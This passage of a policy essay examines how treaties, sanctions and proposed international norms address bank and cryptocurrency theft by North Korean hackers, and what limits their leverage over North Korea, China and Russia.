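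Convicting launderers may do more good than it seems because they are harder to replace than hackers, whose work software can increasingly do. Few people can supply a dozen bank accounts ready to take millions of dollars, and those who can have to live in a place with banks. Alaumary's sentence took one of them out of the business, and his messages gave investigators evidence about his clients.

### Two cybercrime treaties

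Police who want a suspect or server records in another country need that country's help, and treaties set out when it must cooperate. The main such treaty in force is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. It has about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan, most of Europe, Sri Lanka and, since 2018, the Philippines. Bangladesh, China, Russia, India and North Korea had not joined by 2025.

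The Budapest Convention mainly protects evidence. A party can ask another to order a company to preserve data quickly, before the formal request for it arrives, and each party keeps a 24-hour contact point. This would matter in a case like the South Korean attacks of autumn 2026, where useful records sat on servers in several countries and a hosting company might have deleted them within weeks. The convention also requires parties to make hacking and computer fraud crimes, so that a suspect cannot escape because the other country has no such offence. The crimes it covers are extraditable, and a country that refuses to hand over a suspect because the suspect is its own citizen must consider prosecuting if the other country asks.

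Recovering the money gets much less attention. For that, states rely on older agreements such as the 2000 UN convention against organised crime, which lets one party ask another to enforce a confiscation order. Bangladesh and the Philippines are both parties, so Bangladesh can use it to seek enforcement of the Dhaka court's 2025 order. The obstacle is finding a Philippine court willing to accept that RCBC owes the money.

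The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia proposed and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, covers both evidence and money. It keeps much of the Budapest Convention, including the urgent preservation of data and the contact points, and adds extensive rules on the proceeds of crime. Parties must be able to freeze and confiscate proceeds, enforce one another's confiscation orders, and give priority to returning money to its owners or compensating victims. The convention also lets them share electronic evidence on any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

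Some 70 states, including China, Russia and Britain, and the European Union signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Signing only states an intention to ratify. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and almost no states had ratified it by the start of 2026.

Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other rights groups object mainly to the rule on serious crimes. Each government decides which crimes carry four years in prison, and in some countries these include insulting the ruler, reporting on corruption or having a relationship with someone of the same sex. A government could use the convention to ask another for a critic's messages. The groups also say that the safeguards depend too much on national law and that the convention could lead to the prosecution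 of security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws. Large technology companies made similar complaints.

Defenders of the convention point out that a state may refuse a request if it thinks the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or sex. This protects people only if their data is in a country that wants to protect them, so it does not help a journalist whose data is in a country with the same laws as the one making the request.

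A narrower treaty would have been enough for payment theft, since no one seriously disputes that forging payment orders should be a crime. The wide scope won over governments that had stayed out of the Budapest Convention, but it lost the support of some governments whose banks and technology companies hold the evidence. Neither treaty would bring Park Jin Hyok to court, because North Korea could sign both and still refuse to hand him over. A party that breaks its promise to cooperate faces complaints but no penalties.

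### Sanctions

Governments can impose sanctions on hackers they cannot arrest. The US Treasury put Park and his employer, Chosun Expo, on its sanctions list in September 2018, on the day prosecutors published the case against him. A year later it added the Lazarus Group and two smaller North Korean hacking groups. These sanctions freeze any property within US reach that belongs to the target and forbid Americans to deal with the target.

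The EU created its own sanctions for cyberattacks in 2019 and first used them in July 2020. Chosun Expo was on that first list, partly for supporting the Bangladesh Bank theft and the attempt on Tien Phong Bank in Vietnam. The sanctions allow travel bans and asset freezes, but the listing came more than four years after the Bangladesh Bank theft.

Chosun Expo probably had no assets that the EU could freeze. Sanctions work better against the services that thieves rely on. In 2022 and 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned several mixers, which pool many people's cryptocurrency to hide whose coins are whose. One was Tornado Cash, which runs as software on a public blockchain and has no operator who could shut it down. A US appeals court held in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning code that nobody owns, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

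Governments can more easily hurt a company that depends on customers. In October 2025 the Treasury barred US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for Huione, a Cambodian financial group, and from handling payments for it through other banks. It said Huione had laundered at least $4 billion since 2021, including $37 million from North Korean thefts. A payment business that cannot move dollars loses both honest and dishonest customers. Launderers can move to a competitor, but each move takes time and incurs fees.

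North Korea itself is almost out of reach of such measures. In early March 2017, about a year after the Dhaka theft, Swift cut off the North Korean banks that were under UN sanctions, after Belgium stopped allowing it to serve them. It disconnected the last four North Korean banks within days. The thieves had used Bangladesh Bank's connection to Swift, so they had not needed North Korea's.

### Would a norm hold?

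Some governments and researchers have looked for a rule that would bind states before an attack. In March 2017, G20 finance ministers and central bank governors meeting in Baden-Baden warned that malicious use of information technology could disrupt financial services and endanger financial stability. They did not condemn any particular act or promise not to attack one another's banks.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, had proposed such a promise the same month. Under its draft, no state would carry out or knowingly support an operation that intentionally manipulates the data or algorithms of financial institutions. States would also have to help promptly when another state asked them to stop such an operation coming from their territory. The draft did not cover spying on banks or attacks that merely interrupt a service. This made it easier to accept, since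 intelligence agencies read financial data and would not stop doing so. Leaked files published in April 2017 suggested that the US National Security Agency had hacked a company that connects Middle Eastern banks to Swift, although the company denied it.

The proposal covers false payment orders and altered balances, and probably the data destruction that Predatory Sparrow claimed at Bank Sepah. It would not cover an outage like the one in Ghana unless the attackers also changed records.

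Carnegie argued that states already behaved as if they accepted much of the rule. American planners reportedly considered draining Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but dropped the idea for fear of damaging confidence in banks elsewhere. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended that governments not use hacking to change the amounts in financial accounts. This restraint comes from self-interest, because a government loses if people stop trusting the records of what its companies are owed abroad and what reserves it holds at foreign central banks.

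China is the best example of a country with something to lose. It holds more than $3 trillion in foreign exchange reserves and is the world's largest exporter, so a panic over false payment messages would hit its own banks within hours. It also still depends on dollar payments, so the threat of sanctions that would cut it off from them is credible and frightening.

Neither reason applies to North Korea. Its banks are cut off from Swift, it has little foreign trade except with China, and it has no reserves at the New York Fed that a crisis of confidence could endanger. Once a state has been excluded, the threat of exclusion no longer deters it unless it believes it could be let back in. Swift disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under EU sanctions, for example, and Iran negotiated partly to get them back. Swift reconnected most of them in 2016, after the nuclear agreement.

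North Korea once reacted to pressure on its accounts. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for Pyongyang, and Macau froze about $25 million of North Korean deposits. North Korea stayed away from talks on its nuclear programme for more than a year and made the return of the money a condition for progress. It got the money back in 2007. The freeze hurt despite the tiny sum because banks elsewhere had begun to turn North Korean customers away. Two decades of sanctions have since removed most of what the Treasury could threaten in 2005, and theft has replaced some of the lost income.

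Russia stands somewhere between the two. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and removed several of its largest banks from Swift, but other Russian banks still use the network, and oil revenue still arrives through foreign banks. Russia has less reason for restraint than it did in 2017, when it signed the G20 statement, and will have less with each bank that is cut off. This does not make the sanctions wrong, since they were a response to the invasion of Ukraine, but the leverage governments used for them is no longer available to protect payment systems.

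Even a state that would lose nothing in a financial panic may not want to cause one. So far North Korea has stolen from banks and exchanges without trying to bring down the financial system. That restraint would last only as long as it gained more from theft than from destruction, and would offer little protection in a war.

Pressure still works on the brokers, exchanges and banks that stolen money has to pass through before North Korea can buy anything with it. Many of them are in China and Southeast Asia. In March 2020 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, with laundering more than $100 million for North Korean hackers. They have not stood trial, because China does not extradite its citizens, but Chinese banks have had their names and account numbers since then. Beijing could close such accounts without signing a new treaty or admitting anything about North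 Korea.
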